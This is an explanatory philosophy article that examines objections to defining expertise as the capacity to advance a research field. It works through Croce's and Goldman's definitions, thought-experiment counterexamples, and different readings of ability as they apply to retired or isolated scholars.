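# Objections to defining expertise as the capacity to advance a research field

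## The research-based definition and the case for it

In the philosophy of expertise, the research-based definition holds that someone is an expert in a domain if and only if they have the capacity to contribute to its epistemic progress, meaning improvement in what the field knows, understands or has good reason to believe. The philosopher Michel Croce stated the definition most fully in 2019. He argued for it over the novice-based definition, which says an expert is someone who can help others, especially laypeople, with problems in the domain. Critics have answered mostly with cases of people who seem to be experts but cannot advance anything, or who advance a field without knowing it well.

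Eder and Brössel report in *Experts*, a survey of the subject, that no definition of "expert" has won wide acceptance.

The definition of expertise matters because most people who rely on experts cannot check what they hear. In *Experts*, the American epistemologist Alvin Goldman (2001) described the simplest case, in which a novice hears two supposed experts contradict each other, has no useful opinion of their own, and must decide whom to believe. A definition of expertise determines what the novice should look for, though it does not settle whom to believe. If expertise is the capacity to advance a field, the novice should look for signs of research ability, and a gifted explainer who lacks it has no special claim to trust. That explainer may be the right person to ask if expertise is instead the capacity to help laypeople.

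The boundaries of a domain matter too. In *What Do Experts Know?*, written in April 2020, Fileva points out that governments were ordering lockdowns on the advice of epidemiologists. The epidemiologists knew how the virus spread, but they had no special knowledge of how lockdowns affect an economy or people who live alone, and no special standing to weigh one harm against another.

Goldman also separates being an expert from having a reputation as one, since a charlatan can have the reputation and an undiscovered genius can lack it. His definitions concern only being an expert. *Expertise and Cognition*, an online essay, argues that without some objective basis for expertise, climate sceptics could claim the same authority as climate scientists.

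### Cognitive experts, and what a counterexample has to hit

Goldman sets aside people who are experts at doing something, such as violinists, billiards players and textile designers, and asks about cognitive experts, whose expertise lies in judging and understanding. *What is an expert?* similarly distinguishes epistemic experts, who can give strong justifications for a range of claims in a domain, from performative experts, who can carry out a skill well by the standards of a practice. Goldman admits that the distinction is rough, since intellectual work also takes know-how. For example, a pathologist's judgement depends on examining tissue, which is partly a skill of the eye and hand.

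Croce also limits his definition to cognitive expertise, so a counterexample has to be someone whose work is judging what is true. A violinist who adds nothing to anyone's knowledge of music would not count.

An objection also has to challenge one half of the definition or the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* uses the old definition of Cockneys as all and only those born within the sound of Bow Bells, in London. Birth in that area is a necessary condition, because every Cockney meets it, and a sufficient one, because only Cockneys do. "If and only if" means that a condition is both necessary and sufficient.

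For the research-based definition the two claims are these:

- Every expert has the capacity to contribute to the progress of the domain. A single expert who lacks the capacity refutes this.
- Everyone who has the capacity is an expert. A single non-expert who has it refutes this.

Either refutation defeats the definition as stated, but refuting one half does not refute the other. Fileva, for instance, thinks that the ability to contribute to a field is enough to make someone an expert but is probably not something every expert must have. An expert who lacked that ability would support her against Croce, but would not show that a successful researcher might fail to be an expert.

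### Goldman's two definitions

The research-based definition began as half of somebody else's. Goldman's 2001 definition has two parts, which he calls attainment and propensity.

Goldman defines attainment in terms of true belief. An expert has more true beliefs about the domain than most people do, or fewer false ones, or both. Goldman thinks this comparison is not enough, because someone who avoids a few common errors in a population full of them is still not an expert. He therefore also requires the expert to have a substantial body of true beliefs, though he concedes that he cannot say exactly how large it must be.

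Propensity is the disposition to use this stock of information to reach true answers to new questions. An expert facing a new question knows which parts of their knowledge are relevant, how to use them, and which outside sources or instruments to consult. Someone who has learned many facts but doesn't know how to apply them has attainment but lacks propensity.

Goldman also allows a weaker sense of "expert." He distinguishes a domain's primary questions, the ones its researchers mainly want to answer, from secondary questions about the state of the evidence and what prominent researchers think of it. An expert in the strong sense has extensive knowledge of both. Someone who knows the literature thoroughly but is largely wrong on the primary questions is an expert only in the weak sense.

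*Expertise* (Goldman 2016, in print 2018) gives the novice-based definition, which starts from what experts do for other people. Someone is an expert in a domain if and only if they can help others, especially laypersons, solve a variety of problems or carry out an assortment of tasks in that domain that those others could not manage alone. The expert gives this help by passing on distinctive knowledge or skill. Goldman calls this condition CAP, and Croce relabels it NO-CAP, for "novice-oriented".

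This capacity must have some basis in the expert's mind, and Goldman again explains it in terms of truth. He first proposes that experts have more true beliefs and fewer false ones than most people. A stricter version also requires that the absolute number of true beliefs be very substantial. He adds this requirement to deal with the example of an astronomer who has just discovered a distant planet and knows three things about it. She knows more about the planet than anyone else, but Goldman doubts that this makes her an expert on it.

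So the definition has two components, a function and a possession condition, which is whatever a person must have to fulfil the function. Quast (2018), in *Towards a Balanced Account of Expertise*, shows why fulfilling the function is not enough to make someone an expert. In Quast's example, Kobe is a celebrated translator from Swahili into English who delivers brilliant translations on time but secretly outsources them all to freelancers. His clients get what they need, but he is not an expert in translating Swahili, because the competence belongs to the freelancers.

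### How Croce builds the definition

In *On What It Takes to Be an Expert*, Croce keeps this pairing of function and possession condition but changes both. He bases the function on Goldman's propensity, the ability to generate new knowledge in answer to questions within the domain. Under the resulting condition, which Croce calls RO-CAP (for "research-oriented"), an expert in a domain D is someone who "has the capacity to contribute to the epistemic progress of D". The expert does this "by offering true answers to the questions under dispute in D".

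Croce's condition is narrower than Goldman's, from which it comes. Goldman's 2001 wording asks only for true answers to new questions. These include open questions, which the field itself has not settled, but also questions that are new to the person who receives them even though the field settled the relevant principles long ago, as when a doctor applies standard medicine to a patient with an unusual mix of symptoms. The phrase about questions under dispute also has a precedent in Goldman's paper, where the dispute is between two rival experts in front of a layperson, but Croce ties the phrase to the progress of the domain. Treating one more patient correctly does not ordinarily advance medicine, so a person could fully have the propensity Goldman describes but little or none of the capacity Croce requires. Croce does not argue separately for this narrowing, and presents it as an adaptation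 of Goldman's idea to the functional format.

#### Understanding in place of true beliefs

Croce first drops the requirement of fewer false beliefs from the possession condition. People who take no interest in a field, or who doubt that anyone can know anything in it, hold few beliefs about it and so few false ones. He imagines a herbalist who suspends judgement on everything about an experimental cancer treatment. The herbalist has no false beliefs about the treatment, and the oncologists testing it very likely have some, but anyone who wanted to know its side effects would ask the oncologists.

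He then argues against defining expertise in terms of true beliefs. In his example, Denny is a young ski instructor with an extraordinary memory, and his lazy brother Brett has to pass a licensing exam in physiology. The examiners have given every candidate a list of 10,000 questions, and a computer will pick 100 of them for a multiple-choice exam. Denny memorises the whole list with the correct answers. During the exam, Brett sends him screenshots, and within ten minutes Denny sends back the answers, five of them deliberately wrong to avoid suspicion. Brett scores 95% and is the only candidate that year to pass with distinction.

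Denny has far more true beliefs about physiology than most people, and a large number in absolute terms. He has also helped someone solve problems they could not have solved alone. But he is clearly not an expert in physiology.

According to Croce, Denny lacks understanding, a grasp of how the parts of a subject fit together. Croce rejects the explanation that Denny's beliefs lack justification, because Denny took them from a reliable source, the examiners' own list, and had no reason to doubt it. Many epistemologists would say that Denny *knows* the answers, as anyone knows what they have learned from trustworthy testimony. Croce therefore revises the possession condition to require understanding, so that an expert "possesses better understanding of D than most people do".

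Understanding comes in degrees, and Croce, following the philosopher Catherine Elgin, gives it three dimensions. Breadth is the ability to fit a belief about the domain into a wider body of beliefs about it. Depth depends on how many propositions the person's network of beliefs contains and how many non-trivial inferential connections there are between them. Significance is the ability to see which truths matter and why. An expert does better than most people on all three.

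"Most people" is a low standard, though. Fileva observes that anyone who has taken chemistry at college probably knows more chemistry than most people, who have never studied it at that level, but this does not make all such students chemistry experts. They probably also understand chemistry better than most people. If the research-based definition excludes these students, it does so only by requiring the capacity to contribute to the field.

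#### The research-oriented abilities

Croce agrees that understanding alone does not give anyone this capacity. He cites a scholar whom an accident has left unable to do research. More generally, he argues that a talented person may understand a field very well but lack what he calls research-oriented abilities, such as thoroughness, intellectual perseverance, intellectual courage, self-scrutiny, creativity, open-mindedness, curiosity and autonomy.

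Curiosity leads researchers to ask good questions about the field's problems, and creativity helps them come up with possible answers. Thorough researchers notice the small detail that offers a way forward. Perseverance keeps them working when they meet obstacles, courage lets them defend a view even when doing so is risky, and open-mindedness lets them take alternatives seriously.

The philosopher David Coady had argued that great understanding already shows that a person has such abilities, in which case the list adds nothing. Croce replies that understanding can come from sheer talent as well as from intellectual virtue. This seems right, since a brilliant student could master everything on the syllabus and never wonder about anything outside it. But Croce's reply does not address whether such a person should lose the title of expert.

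### The argument against the novice-based definition

With both definitions in their improved form, Croce argues that only the research-based one survives. Laid out step by step, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A definition of "expert" should state the function that experts fulfil in a community, and the ability to fulfil it should belong to all experts and to nobody else.
2. There are two candidates for the function, helping laypeople and advancing the domain.
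3. Some people who are not experts can help laypeople.
4. Some experts cannot help laypeople.
5. So helping laypeople is not the function.
6. The capacity to advance the domain sorts the same people correctly.
7. So advancing the domain is the function.

Croce uses two examples, Loren and Yaos, to establish the third step. Loren is a grandmother with a vague and basic grasp of zoology who explains to her grandson how fish breathe. Yaos has just started an introductory Portuguese course and teaches what she learned in class to a friend who knows no Portuguese. Because each helps someone who knows less, Croce calls them epistemic authorities for the people they help, but he thinks it plain that neither is an expert. They do not even understand their subjects better than most people do. He concludes that a person can fulfil the novice-based function with far less than its possession condition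 requires.

This is the weakest part of the case. Goldman's wording asks for the capacity to help with "a variety of problems", and Loren helps with only one question. Yaos can help with more problems, but only for pupils who know no Portuguese. Goldman's absolute threshold would exclude both women. Croce has already argued against the threshold, using the example of Emma, who belongs to a closed community under a faith healer and has read an introductory medical textbook. Emma can correct her neighbours' beliefs about medicine, so helping laypeople seems not to require a threshold. That may be right if helping *anyone* is enough. But a defender of the novice-based definition could require an expert to be able to help most people in the society with many of the domain's problems, and Loren and Yaos would then no longer be a difficulty.

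Denny would still count as an expert. His 10,000 answers cover many kinds of problems, and nearly everybody would need his help with them. Croce uses him mainly to argue that expertise should be defined by understanding instead of true belief, but he is a better counterexample to the novice-based definition than Loren or Yaos.

For the fourth step, Croce describes Shyler, a chemist who has advanced her field through discoveries and publications but cannot explain anything to anybody. She has no social skills and deals with people only as much as she must to keep her research post. Croce takes her discoveries to be enough to make her an expert. A second paper, *Objective Expertise and Functionalist Constraints* (Croce, 2019), describes a similar case, a physicist nicknamed Ivory Tower who is developing cameras that see through walls and refuses to discuss his work with outsiders.

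A defender of the novice-based definition could try to include Shyler in two ways. The first is to count indirect help, since her results will eventually let somebody else answer a layperson's questions. Croce considers this and rejects it, because "helping" then becomes so loose that Shyler and Yaos no longer share any specific capacity. The second comes from a footnote in Goldman's 2016 paper, where he grants that teaching is arguably a separate skill and says that people usually earn the label "expert" through the difficulty of the task itself. This counts Shyler as an expert, but not because she can pass knowledge on, which was the distinctive part of the definition.

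Goldman might do better to rely on the word "others". CAP refers to helping others, *especially* laypersons, and to clients who are not laypersons. Shyler's papers help fellow chemists with problems they could not solve alone. On this reading she qualifies as an expert without any stretching of the definition, but the definition is then considerably closer to Croce's.

Shyler's case therefore counts strongly against any definition that requires skill with laypeople. Grundmann also rejects Croce's definition, but in *Experts* he readily accepts that experts may have no teaching ability at all.

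Croce's further objection to the novice-based definition is that better understanding does not by itself enable anyone to help a layperson. The helper also needs what he calls novice-oriented abilities, such as sensitivity to what the other person does not follow. This is true, but it cannot favour his own view, because better understanding does not by itself enable anyone to advance a field either. He solves this problem by adding a list of abilities to the research-based definition, and novice-oriented abilities can be added to the novice-based definition in the same way.

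### Whether defeating one rival is enough

Even if Denny and Shyler show that the novice-based definition fails, the research-based definition follows only if there are no other alternatives. Croce speaks of two main approaches and does not claim that no others are possible. The most awkward alternative for his argument is Goldman's 2001 definition, which he started from, with both of its parts kept. The table shows what each definition implies about Croce's four cases, using his reading of the novice-based definition.

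| Case | Novice-based | Research-based | Goldman's 2001 definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denny, who memorised the answers | Expert | Not an expert | Not an expert: cannot handle new questions |
| Loren, on how fish breathe | Expert | Not an expert | Not an expert: knows too little |
| Yaos, on Portuguese | Expert | Not an expert | Not an expert: knows too little |
| Shyler, the isolated chemist | Not an expert | Expert | Expert |

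The last two columns agree in every row. Croce's objection to true belief works against a definition that requires attainment alone, but Goldman's 2001 definition requires more. Denny fails that definition and Croce's for the same reason: he cannot answer a question that is not on the list. Croce also considers a variant in which the field is algebra and Denny memorises propositions about its methods as well, and he points out that Denny still could not do research in it. Denny could not solve an unfamiliar exercise either. The case shows that an expert must be able to reason with what they know, but it does not support the further claim that they must be able to reach results that are new to the field.

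Other definitions pass the same test without mentioning progress. Fileva requires relevant true beliefs, deeper understanding, and the ability to form justified beliefs about the subject without relying entirely on another expert's word. Denny relies on the examiners' list for everything, Loren and Yaos have no deep understanding, and Shyler meets all three requirements. Grundmann defines experts by the evidence they hold and their skill in reasoning from it, and his definition also gives the same verdicts as Croce's, or nearly the same.

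Croce can reply that Goldman's 2001 definition covers what experts have and what they can do with it, but not what function they serve. Someone who accepts the first step of the argument will count that omission as a defect, and among definitions that name a function, the research-based one does better on these cases.

The argument then depends almost entirely on its first step. Goldman and Quast accept that step, as Croce does, so he can fairly use it against them, but it has less force against anyone else. Grundmann denies that a social function can define expertise at all. He allows that experts typically teach laypeople and contribute to progress, but holds that they tend to do so because of the competence that makes them experts. Eder and Brössel also have doubts on historical grounds, since the legal scholars of ancient Rome, the gentleman researchers of the British Empire and the economists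 of today have played very different roles in their societies but share superior knowledge and ability. Croce himself loosened the tie between expertise and research in his second paper, which recognizes expert practitioners as well as expert innovators.

Croce also does not show that the two halves of his definition pick out the same people. At the end of his argument, he describes understanding together with the research-oriented abilities as "at least necessary" for picking out the people who can advance a field. He does not show that they are sufficient, and he says that no conclusive list of the abilities is available. A person might therefore have the understanding and the abilities he describes and still be unable to contribute. This matters to a novice deciding whom to trust. If she establishes that a geologist understands the subject deeply and is curious, careful and persistent,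 she still has not established that the geologist is an expert in Croce's sense, because the geologist may lack something else that Croce does not identify.

The case of the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan challenges even the claim that understanding is necessary for advancing a field. Ramanujan certainly advanced mathematics, and he saw the correct solutions to many hard problems without having proofs of them. Grundmann concludes that he was an expert who did not understand why his results were true. Eder and Brössel disagree because they think Ramanujan's insight, as his Cambridge host G. H. Hardy described it, looks like a textbook case of the grasp that constitutes understanding, and that he lacked only the form of proof then standard. Their reading is more plausible on Croce's conception of understanding, which requires a grasp of connections but not the ability to write out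 a proof. It does imply that understanding can be hard to detect in someone else, even for other mathematicians.

Eder and Brössel object that Croce leaves unclear what the capacity to advance a field requires. Anyone who knows something that others in the field do not could advance it a little. For example, a birdwatcher who has seen a rare species in an unexpected place can add to ornithology by telling an ornithologist. If this is enough, the definition includes many people whom nobody would call experts. Croce plainly has larger contributions in mind, on the scale of Marie Curie's or at least Shyler's, but he never says how large a contribution a person must be able to make, or in what circumstances.

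## Ability to contribute and record of contributions

The phrase "capacity to contribute" could refer to what a person has already done for a field, what they could do under good conditions, or what they can do under current ones. Croce never says which he means, and two of his examples suggest different answers. He counts the isolated chemist Shyler as an expert because of "the very fact that she made discoveries", which concerns her past. But he holds that the scholar who can no longer do research after a car accident has lost the capacity, even though she has published dozens of important articles.

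Croce could reply that Shyler's discoveries are only evidence of an ability she still has. This is probably what he means, since he concludes that she is an expert because her understanding and research-oriented abilities let her advance chemistry. But "ability" has more than one sense, and who counts as an expert under the definition depends on which sense is used.

### The three readings

For a person S, a domain D and a time t, the possible readings are:

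- On the record reading, S is an expert in D at t if and only if S has contributed to the epistemic progress of D by t.
- On the ability reading, S is an expert in D at t if and only if S could, at t, contribute to the epistemic progress of D under suitable conditions, whether or not S ever has.
- On the situated reading, S is an expert in D at t if and only if S could contribute to the epistemic progress of D at t in S's actual health, post and circumstances.

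The definitions include a time because people can gain and lose expertise. Anyone who satisfies the situated reading also satisfies the ability reading, as long as their actual conditions count as suitable. Someone with a record of contributions may satisfy neither reading, because a person can make a discovery and later forget everything that made it possible.

Eder and Brössel draw a related distinction between backward-looking and forward-looking features of experts. Experts must have some past epistemic achievements (backward-looking), and people also expect them to be capable of new ones (forward-looking). Goldman's distinction between attainment and propensity is one version of this.

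Croce requires experts to understand their domain better than most people do. This feature is backward-looking because it concerns past epistemic achievements, while the capacity to contribute is forward-looking. The backward-looking feature differs from a record of contributions, since epistemic achievements include coming to know or understand something, and a student can do a great deal of that without adding anything to the field. Reading the capacity to contribute as a record of contributions would make it backward-looking too, and the definition would no longer cover what an expert can still do.

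### Abilities and what can block them

Philosophers who study abilities distinguish general from specific ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) describes a trained tennis player standing at the service line with a racquet and a ball. She has everything she needs to serve, so she has the specific ability to do it. A similar player with no racquet and miles from any court lacks the specific ability but still has the general one, because she is trained and has served many times before. The ability reading defines expertise as a general ability to advance a field, while the situated reading defines it as a specific one.

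General abilities resemble dispositions such as fragility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), nothing about an object's actual behaviour seems necessary for it to have its dispositions. A glass can be fragile and never break. If abilities work the same way, a person could be able to advance a field without ever having done so.

A crystal glass stuffed with styrofoam will not break when struck, but it is still fragile. Philosophers say that the packaging masks the disposition. Masking a disposition is different from losing it. In *Finkish Dispositions*, the philosopher David Lewis mentions glass-blowers, who anneal a newly made joint (heat it and let it cool slowly) to make it less fragile. Annealing changes the glass itself, whereas stuffing it with styrofoam does not.

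*Robust Virtue Epistemology and the Ontology of Complete Competences* (Gómez Alonso, 2021) summarises the philosopher Ernest Sosa's more detailed scheme for cognitive competences, in which a complete competence has three parts. The seat is the person's underlying skill, the shape is their overall internal condition at the time, and the situation is the external circumstances in which they act. A good driver who is drunk has the seat but is in bad shape. A good, sober driver on sheet ice has the seat and the shape but is in a bad situation. An expert needs only the seat on the ability reading, but all three parts on the situated reading.

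Suppose that Shyler, the chemist, falls asleep. She still has her skill but is in the wrong shape to use it, since nobody does chemistry while asleep. If the situated reading required a complete competence at every moment, she would absurdly stop being an expert every night. A defender can reply that a contribution to chemistry, unlike a tennis serve, may take months, so whether Shyler can contribute "now" has to be a question about a period of months, nights included. The same reply applies if she has flu for a week.

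Now suppose that the chemist falls seriously ill and spends two years in bed. On the situated reading, she is not an expert until she recovers, because two years is too long to count as "now". On the ability reading, it depends on what the illness has done to her. If she could return to work after recovering and catch up with some reading, she kept the ability and the illness only stopped her from using it, as styrofoam packing stops a fragile glass from breaking. If she would have to learn chemistry again, she has lost the ability, much as a glass loses its fragility when it is annealed. Some cases will fall in between, since skill can fade gradually during a long illness.

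Finally, suppose that Shyler is well again but her university closes her laboratory. The closure doesn't affect her skill or health. On the philosopher Kadri Vihvelin's view, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Shyler keeps her narrow abilities, which depend only on her internal constitution, but loses a wide ability, which also depends on her surroundings. On the situated reading, Shyler would not be an expert, but an exact duplicate of her with a laboratory would be. How much she loses also depends on her branch of chemistry, because a theoretical chemist can do a lot with a desk and a computer.

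If expertise is defined by a record of contributions, Shyler is an expert even when she is asleep, ill or out of work, because she has already made discoveries.

### Being able and being willing

Someone may be able to advance a field but not want to. Quast treats willingness as a separate component of expertise, alongside competence at the task and the ability to explain one's performance.

In one of Quast's examples, a wine enthusiast reliably identifies producers, blends and vintages in blind tastings but is unable or unwilling to explain how she does it. Quast thinks she is still plainly competent. In another, a wine expert offers to buy an inherited cellar for far less than the heir expected. The price is exactly right, but the expert cannot or will not explain it when the heir asks. Quast thinks the heir may then withdraw the title of expert, because experts serve clients and clients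 need grounds for trust. On his view, a person can therefore stop being an expert through repeated or serious refusals to explain, without becoming less competent.

Croce replies with the example of Ivory Tower, a physicist who refuses to discuss his work but still seems to be an expert. The example is convincing up to a point, but Ivory Tower is willing to do research and refuses only to explain it. A harder case for the research-based definition would be a chemist who keeps her laboratory and funding and could produce good work within the year if she tried, but prefers to spend her days sailing.

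Her wishes make no difference on any of the three readings. She counts as an expert on the ability and situated readings because both concern what she could do, and on the record reading if she has contributed in the past. This seems right. If her university needed to know whether a new compound was likely to be unstable, her love of sailing would be no reason to doubt her answer. Goldman similarly allows that a person can be an expert while hiding it from everyone.

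However, Croce's list of research-oriented abilities makes the separation less clear, because it includes curiosity and perseverance, which depend partly on what a person cares about. If the sailing chemist is still curious about chemistry but likes sailing more, she has what Croce requires. If she is no longer curious about chemistry at all, she lacks one of the traits on his list, and so seems to have lost the capacity itself, not just the wish to use it. Croce does not discuss such a case.

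A strong enough aversion can also make someone unable to act. The philosopher Keith Lehrer imagined a man with a pathological aversion to small red sweets. He would succeed in taking one if he chose to, but he cannot choose to. This is a counterexample to the simple theory that a person can do something if and only if they would do it if they tried. A research equivalent might be a chemist who has been unable to enter a laboratory since an explosion killed her colleague. She would do good work if she tried, but she can't bring herself to try.

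One rough test is whether an ordinary incentive, such as a large salary or a friend's need for the drug she was developing, would get her back to work. If so, she is unwilling to contribute; if not, she is unable to in her present condition. Under the situated reading, being unable means she is not an expert, but under the ability reading she still is, because her skill in chemistry is undamaged.

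### Arguments for and against each reading

The main argument for the record reading is that it relies on what someone has done. A discovery proves that the discoverer was able to make it, at least on that occasion, whereas claims about what someone could discover are easy to make and hard to refute.

But the record reading excludes the brilliant newcomer who understands the field and is about to transform it but has not yet published anything. It also seems to reverse the order of explanation. People explain a discovery partly by the discoverer's expertise, which makes sense only if she had that expertise beforehand, but on the record reading she becomes an expert by making the discovery. Quast says, relatedly, that an expert's achievements result from her dispositions, so the dispositions are more fundamental.

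The record reading also counts people as experts after they have lost their knowledge. Someone who made one discovery at thirty and has forgotten the whole subject by seventy still has that discovery on their record. A defender could require a recent contribution, say within ten years. But the obvious reason for a time limit is that people's abilities fade, and anyone who gives that reason is treating the record as evidence of ability, which is how the ability reading treats it.

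The ability reading is probably the best interpretation of Croce's definition. It avoids these problems, fits the word "capacity" best, and agrees with Croce's reply to Quast, where he gives conceptual priority to an expert's dispositions.

The main drawback of defining expertise as the ability to contribute, rather than as a record of contributions, is that abilities are hard to verify. We can tell that a crystal glass is fragile without hitting it because other glasses of the same kind have broken. This kind of inference is less reliable for researchers, since two people with the same training and marks may differ greatly in whether they can find anything new. Often the only way to find out is to wait. A newcomer may have the ability, but a layperson who has to decide today whether to trust her can't observe it.

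"Suitable conditions" also needs a limit. If the conditions could include ten years of further study, most bright teenagers would already be experts. But the conditions must include some kinds of help. Eder and Brössel mention Stephen Hawking, who went on contributing to physics with technical assistance despite severe illness. They suggest that people might refuse to call someone an expert if that person could not advance science even with the most elaborate assistance imaginable, such as a device that reads minds. A reasonable rule would be that suitable conditions may supply health, time, money, equipment and means of communication, but not understanding or research skill.

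The situated reading's appeal is more practical. A funding body that wants a problem solved this year needs someone who can work on it this year, and a general ability that nobody can use will not help. The philosopher Randolph Clarke argues more theoretically that if an obstacle would stop someone from doing something, and neither the obstacle nor its effect on them is up to them, then they are in an ordinary sense unable to do it, whatever their general capacity. In this sense, a chemist with no laboratory is unable to do experiments.

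Still, it is hard to accept that losing a job can end someone's expertise. The chemist knows as much and reasons as well the day after her dismissal as the day before. If another university hires her, the definition implies that she regains her expertise without learning anything.

Some ordinary language seems to tie expertise to a post. Quast gives the example of a CV whose author "worked for four years as an expert for gender equality" at the United Nations. He takes "expert" here to refer to a role. The person presumably had the relevant competence before signing the contract and kept it after leaving, so only the role lasted four years. The same explanation applies to the chemist, who has lost her role as a research chemist but not her competence. The situated reading is therefore a better account of who is available to advance a field than of who is an expert in it.

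### How much, and how often?

The definition needs a threshold on either reading. Croce does not say how large a contribution must be or how reliably an expert must be able to make one. If the definition instead requires a record of contributions, it must specify how many are enough.

The philosopher Romy Jaster's theory of abilities would set the threshold as a proportion of successes. Put simply, someone has an ability if and only if they succeed in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant possible situations in which they intend to. This allows for failure, as any theory of abilities should, since a good golfer who misses an easy putt is still able to sink such putts. Applied to research, the theory would make someone an expert if they advanced the field in a sufficiently high proportion of the suitable situations in which they set out to.

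It is difficult to say what proportion of research questions an expert must be able to make progress on. Most research ideas fail, so a researcher who makes progress on one question in ten may be doing very well. It is no easier to say how often an expert must make progress. The mathematician Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for about seven years before he announced a proof in 1993, so a yearly quota of results would have been a poor measure of his ability. Size and frequency also trade off against each other, and Croce's definition gives no way to compare a person who could add a minor measurement every month with one capable of a single great theorem in a lifetime.

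The ability reading also requires specifying the situations in which a person must be able to succeed, since some abilities can be exercised in a wide range of conditions and others only in a narrow one. A doctoral student may produce good results when her supervisor chooses the problem and suggests the method, but none when she works alone. If supervision counts as a suitable condition, she is already an expert under the ability reading.

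Quast thinks looking for a general threshold is pointless, because the service people need from an expert determines the standard. His seven-year-old son counts as a competent free-throw shooter in the schoolyard with a success rate of 0.35, but that rate would be far too low for the basketball player Dirk Nowitzki. *On How Expertise Ascriptions Work* (Quast, 2020) develops this into the view that the truth of a claim that someone is an expert depends partly on the standards that apply where the claim is assessed.

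Croce rejects this kind of flexibility because he thinks it would count far too many people as experts. One would be his aunt Renata, who helps people in an Italian village like and comment on Facebook posts but knows little else about social networks. He also thinks that the more the standard depends on laypeople's needs, the more likely laypeople are to trust non-experts. He says that someone who has learned to repair one particular leaky pipe is not an expert, because they would be unreliable in similar situations where a proficient plumber would succeed. This requires experts to be reliable across a range of situations, and the requirement could be extended to research. But it doesn't settle how large or frequent a researcher's contributions must be, and Croce needs his own answer to that because he rejects Quast's.

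The threshold for expertise could be the ability to make one original contribution of roughly the size a doctorate normally requires. This would exclude people who could add only a stray observation. But it would count almost everyone with a recent doctorate as an expert, which is a lower bar than Croce's examples of Marie Curie and the neurobiologist Rita Levi Montalcini suggest.

The research-based definition handles historical figures better than a definition that sets a fixed quantity of truth as the threshold for expertise. Eder and Brössel report the philosopher Jamie Watson's argument that, with such a threshold, even Newton might never have been an expert, since most of his astrophysical beliefs were false. Watson suggests making the threshold relative to a time. The capacity to advance a field is already relative to a time, because what counts as an advance depends on what the field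 has achieved so far. Under the research-based definition, Newton was an expert because he could advance the physics of 1687, even though he could not have contributed to today's physics without years of study.

Three hypothetical chemists show how much the readings differ, even if the threshold is only one modest contribution. The first is a newcomer to a well-equipped laboratory who is capable of original work but has not yet contributed anything. The second published one useful result forty years ago, then went into administration and has since forgotten most of the subject. The third is a capable experimenter with several good papers who lost her post last year and has no access to a laboratory.

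| Person | Record reading | Ability reading | Situated reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gifted newcomer | Not an expert | Expert | Expert |
| Scholar with one old result | Expert | Not an expert | Not an expert |
| Capable researcher without a post | Expert | Expert | Not an expert |

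## Retired, injured and isolated scholars

Many people with a reputation as experts will never advance their field again. Some have retired, some are ill, and some have cut themselves off from other researchers. The objection that some of them are still experts runs as follows:

1. If the research-based definition is true, everyone who is an expert in a domain at a given time has the capacity, at that time, to contribute to its progress.
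2. At least one scholar has lost that capacity.
3. That same scholar is still an expert in the domain.
4. So someone is an expert in the domain without having the capacity.
5. So the research-based definition is false.

Premise 1 only restates half of the definition, so a defender has to reject premise 2 or premise 3 in every case critics raise. Rejecting premise 2 means saying that the scholar could still contribute, but something prevents her or she doesn't want to. Rejecting premise 3 means saying that she was an expert but no longer is.

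People go on calling a retired professor an expert partly out of courtesy, as they go on calling him "professor", so this usage is a bad reason to accept premise 3. A better test is whether someone with a hard question about the current state of the field would get about as good an answer from the retired scholar as from an active researcher.

### Stopping by choice

Suppose Vera, a geneticist, retired in 2010. She still reads the journals every week and can often tell which experiment someone should run next, but she would rather work in her garden than run it. Like the chemist who prefers sailing, Vera is able to contribute but unwilling, so premise 2 is false in her case. She counts as an expert on all three readings, though on the situated reading only if some laboratory would take her back.

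The Russian mathematician Grigori Perelman is a famous real example of a scholar who withdrew from his field. In 2002 and 2003 he posted three papers online that proved the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about three-dimensional shapes that had been open for about a century. He left his post at the Steklov Institute in St Petersburg in 2005, refused the Fields Medal in 2006, and turned down a million-dollar prize for the proof in 2010. He has published no mathematics since those three papers.

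Perelman is not a clear counterexample, because the definition concerns what he could do, and leaving an institute doesn't make a mathematician unable to prove theorems. His silence is also weak evidence that he has lost the ability, since he published very little between the mid-1990s and 2002 and was working on the proof for much of that time. Outsiders can't tell whether he has followed the subject since. If he has, and has kept his skill, he is an expert on all three readings. If he hasn't, he would have to catch up on more than twenty years of other people's work to reach the current open questions.

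### Falling behind the field

Helen also retired from genetics in 2010, and she has not read a journal since. In 2012 researchers showed that they could program a bacterial system called CRISPR to cut DNA at a chosen place, and gene editing has changed which experiments geneticists can do. Helen remembers everything she knew in 2010, but if someone asked her today which open question to work on, or how, her answer would probably be out of date.

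Helen can't advance present-day genetics, even with money and a laboratory, because she would first have to learn a lot of new genetics. She is also no longer an expert in it, so premise 3 is false of her. Bennington (2020), in *On the Epistemic Significance of Expert Conversion*, reports the philosopher John Hardwig's view that a competent expert knows what counts as a good reason in her domain and "must have kept herself up to date with those reasons". Helen hasn't kept up, and the ability and situated readings correctly imply that she is not an expert, while the record reading wrongly implies that she is one because her papers still exist.

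How quickly this happens depends on the field. A scholar of Latin grammar who stopped reading in 2010 might need only a month in a library to catch up, and it would be odd to say that she had lost her expertise. Helen's case also shows that people can stop being experts without changing themselves, because their field changes. This need not conflict with the philosopher Elizabeth Fricker's claim, which Bennington adopts, that expertise is a relatively stable property of a person and does not come from accidents of time and place. A stable property can still be lost, and Helen's expertise took years to lapse.

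Helen may have been an expert in genetics in 2010, and she may also be an expert today on genetics as it stood in 2010. These claims are easy to confuse, but either can be true of a person without the other. Ferreira Filho, in *Outlines for a Metatheory of Expertise from the Veritistic Approach*, quotes the philosopher Jamie Watson's suggestion that Newton was an expert in his own time but would not be one today, and Grundmann says much the same of the astronomer Ptolemy. A living historian, meanwhile, may be an expert on the physics of 1687 without ever having been able to advance physics.

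Expertise about a past state of a field can be useful. If a court had to decide whether a paternity test done in 2008 met the standards of the time, Helen might be a better witness than a young geneticist who has never used the method. The research-based definition can accommodate this only indirectly. Nobody can now advance the genetics of 2010, since its open questions have either been settled or passed to present-day genetics. But people can still add to what is known about it, as historians do. Under the definition, Helen could therefore count as an expert in the history of genetics if she could explain why laboratories trusted a method that later turned out to be unreliable, but not if she could only recall what the textbooks said.

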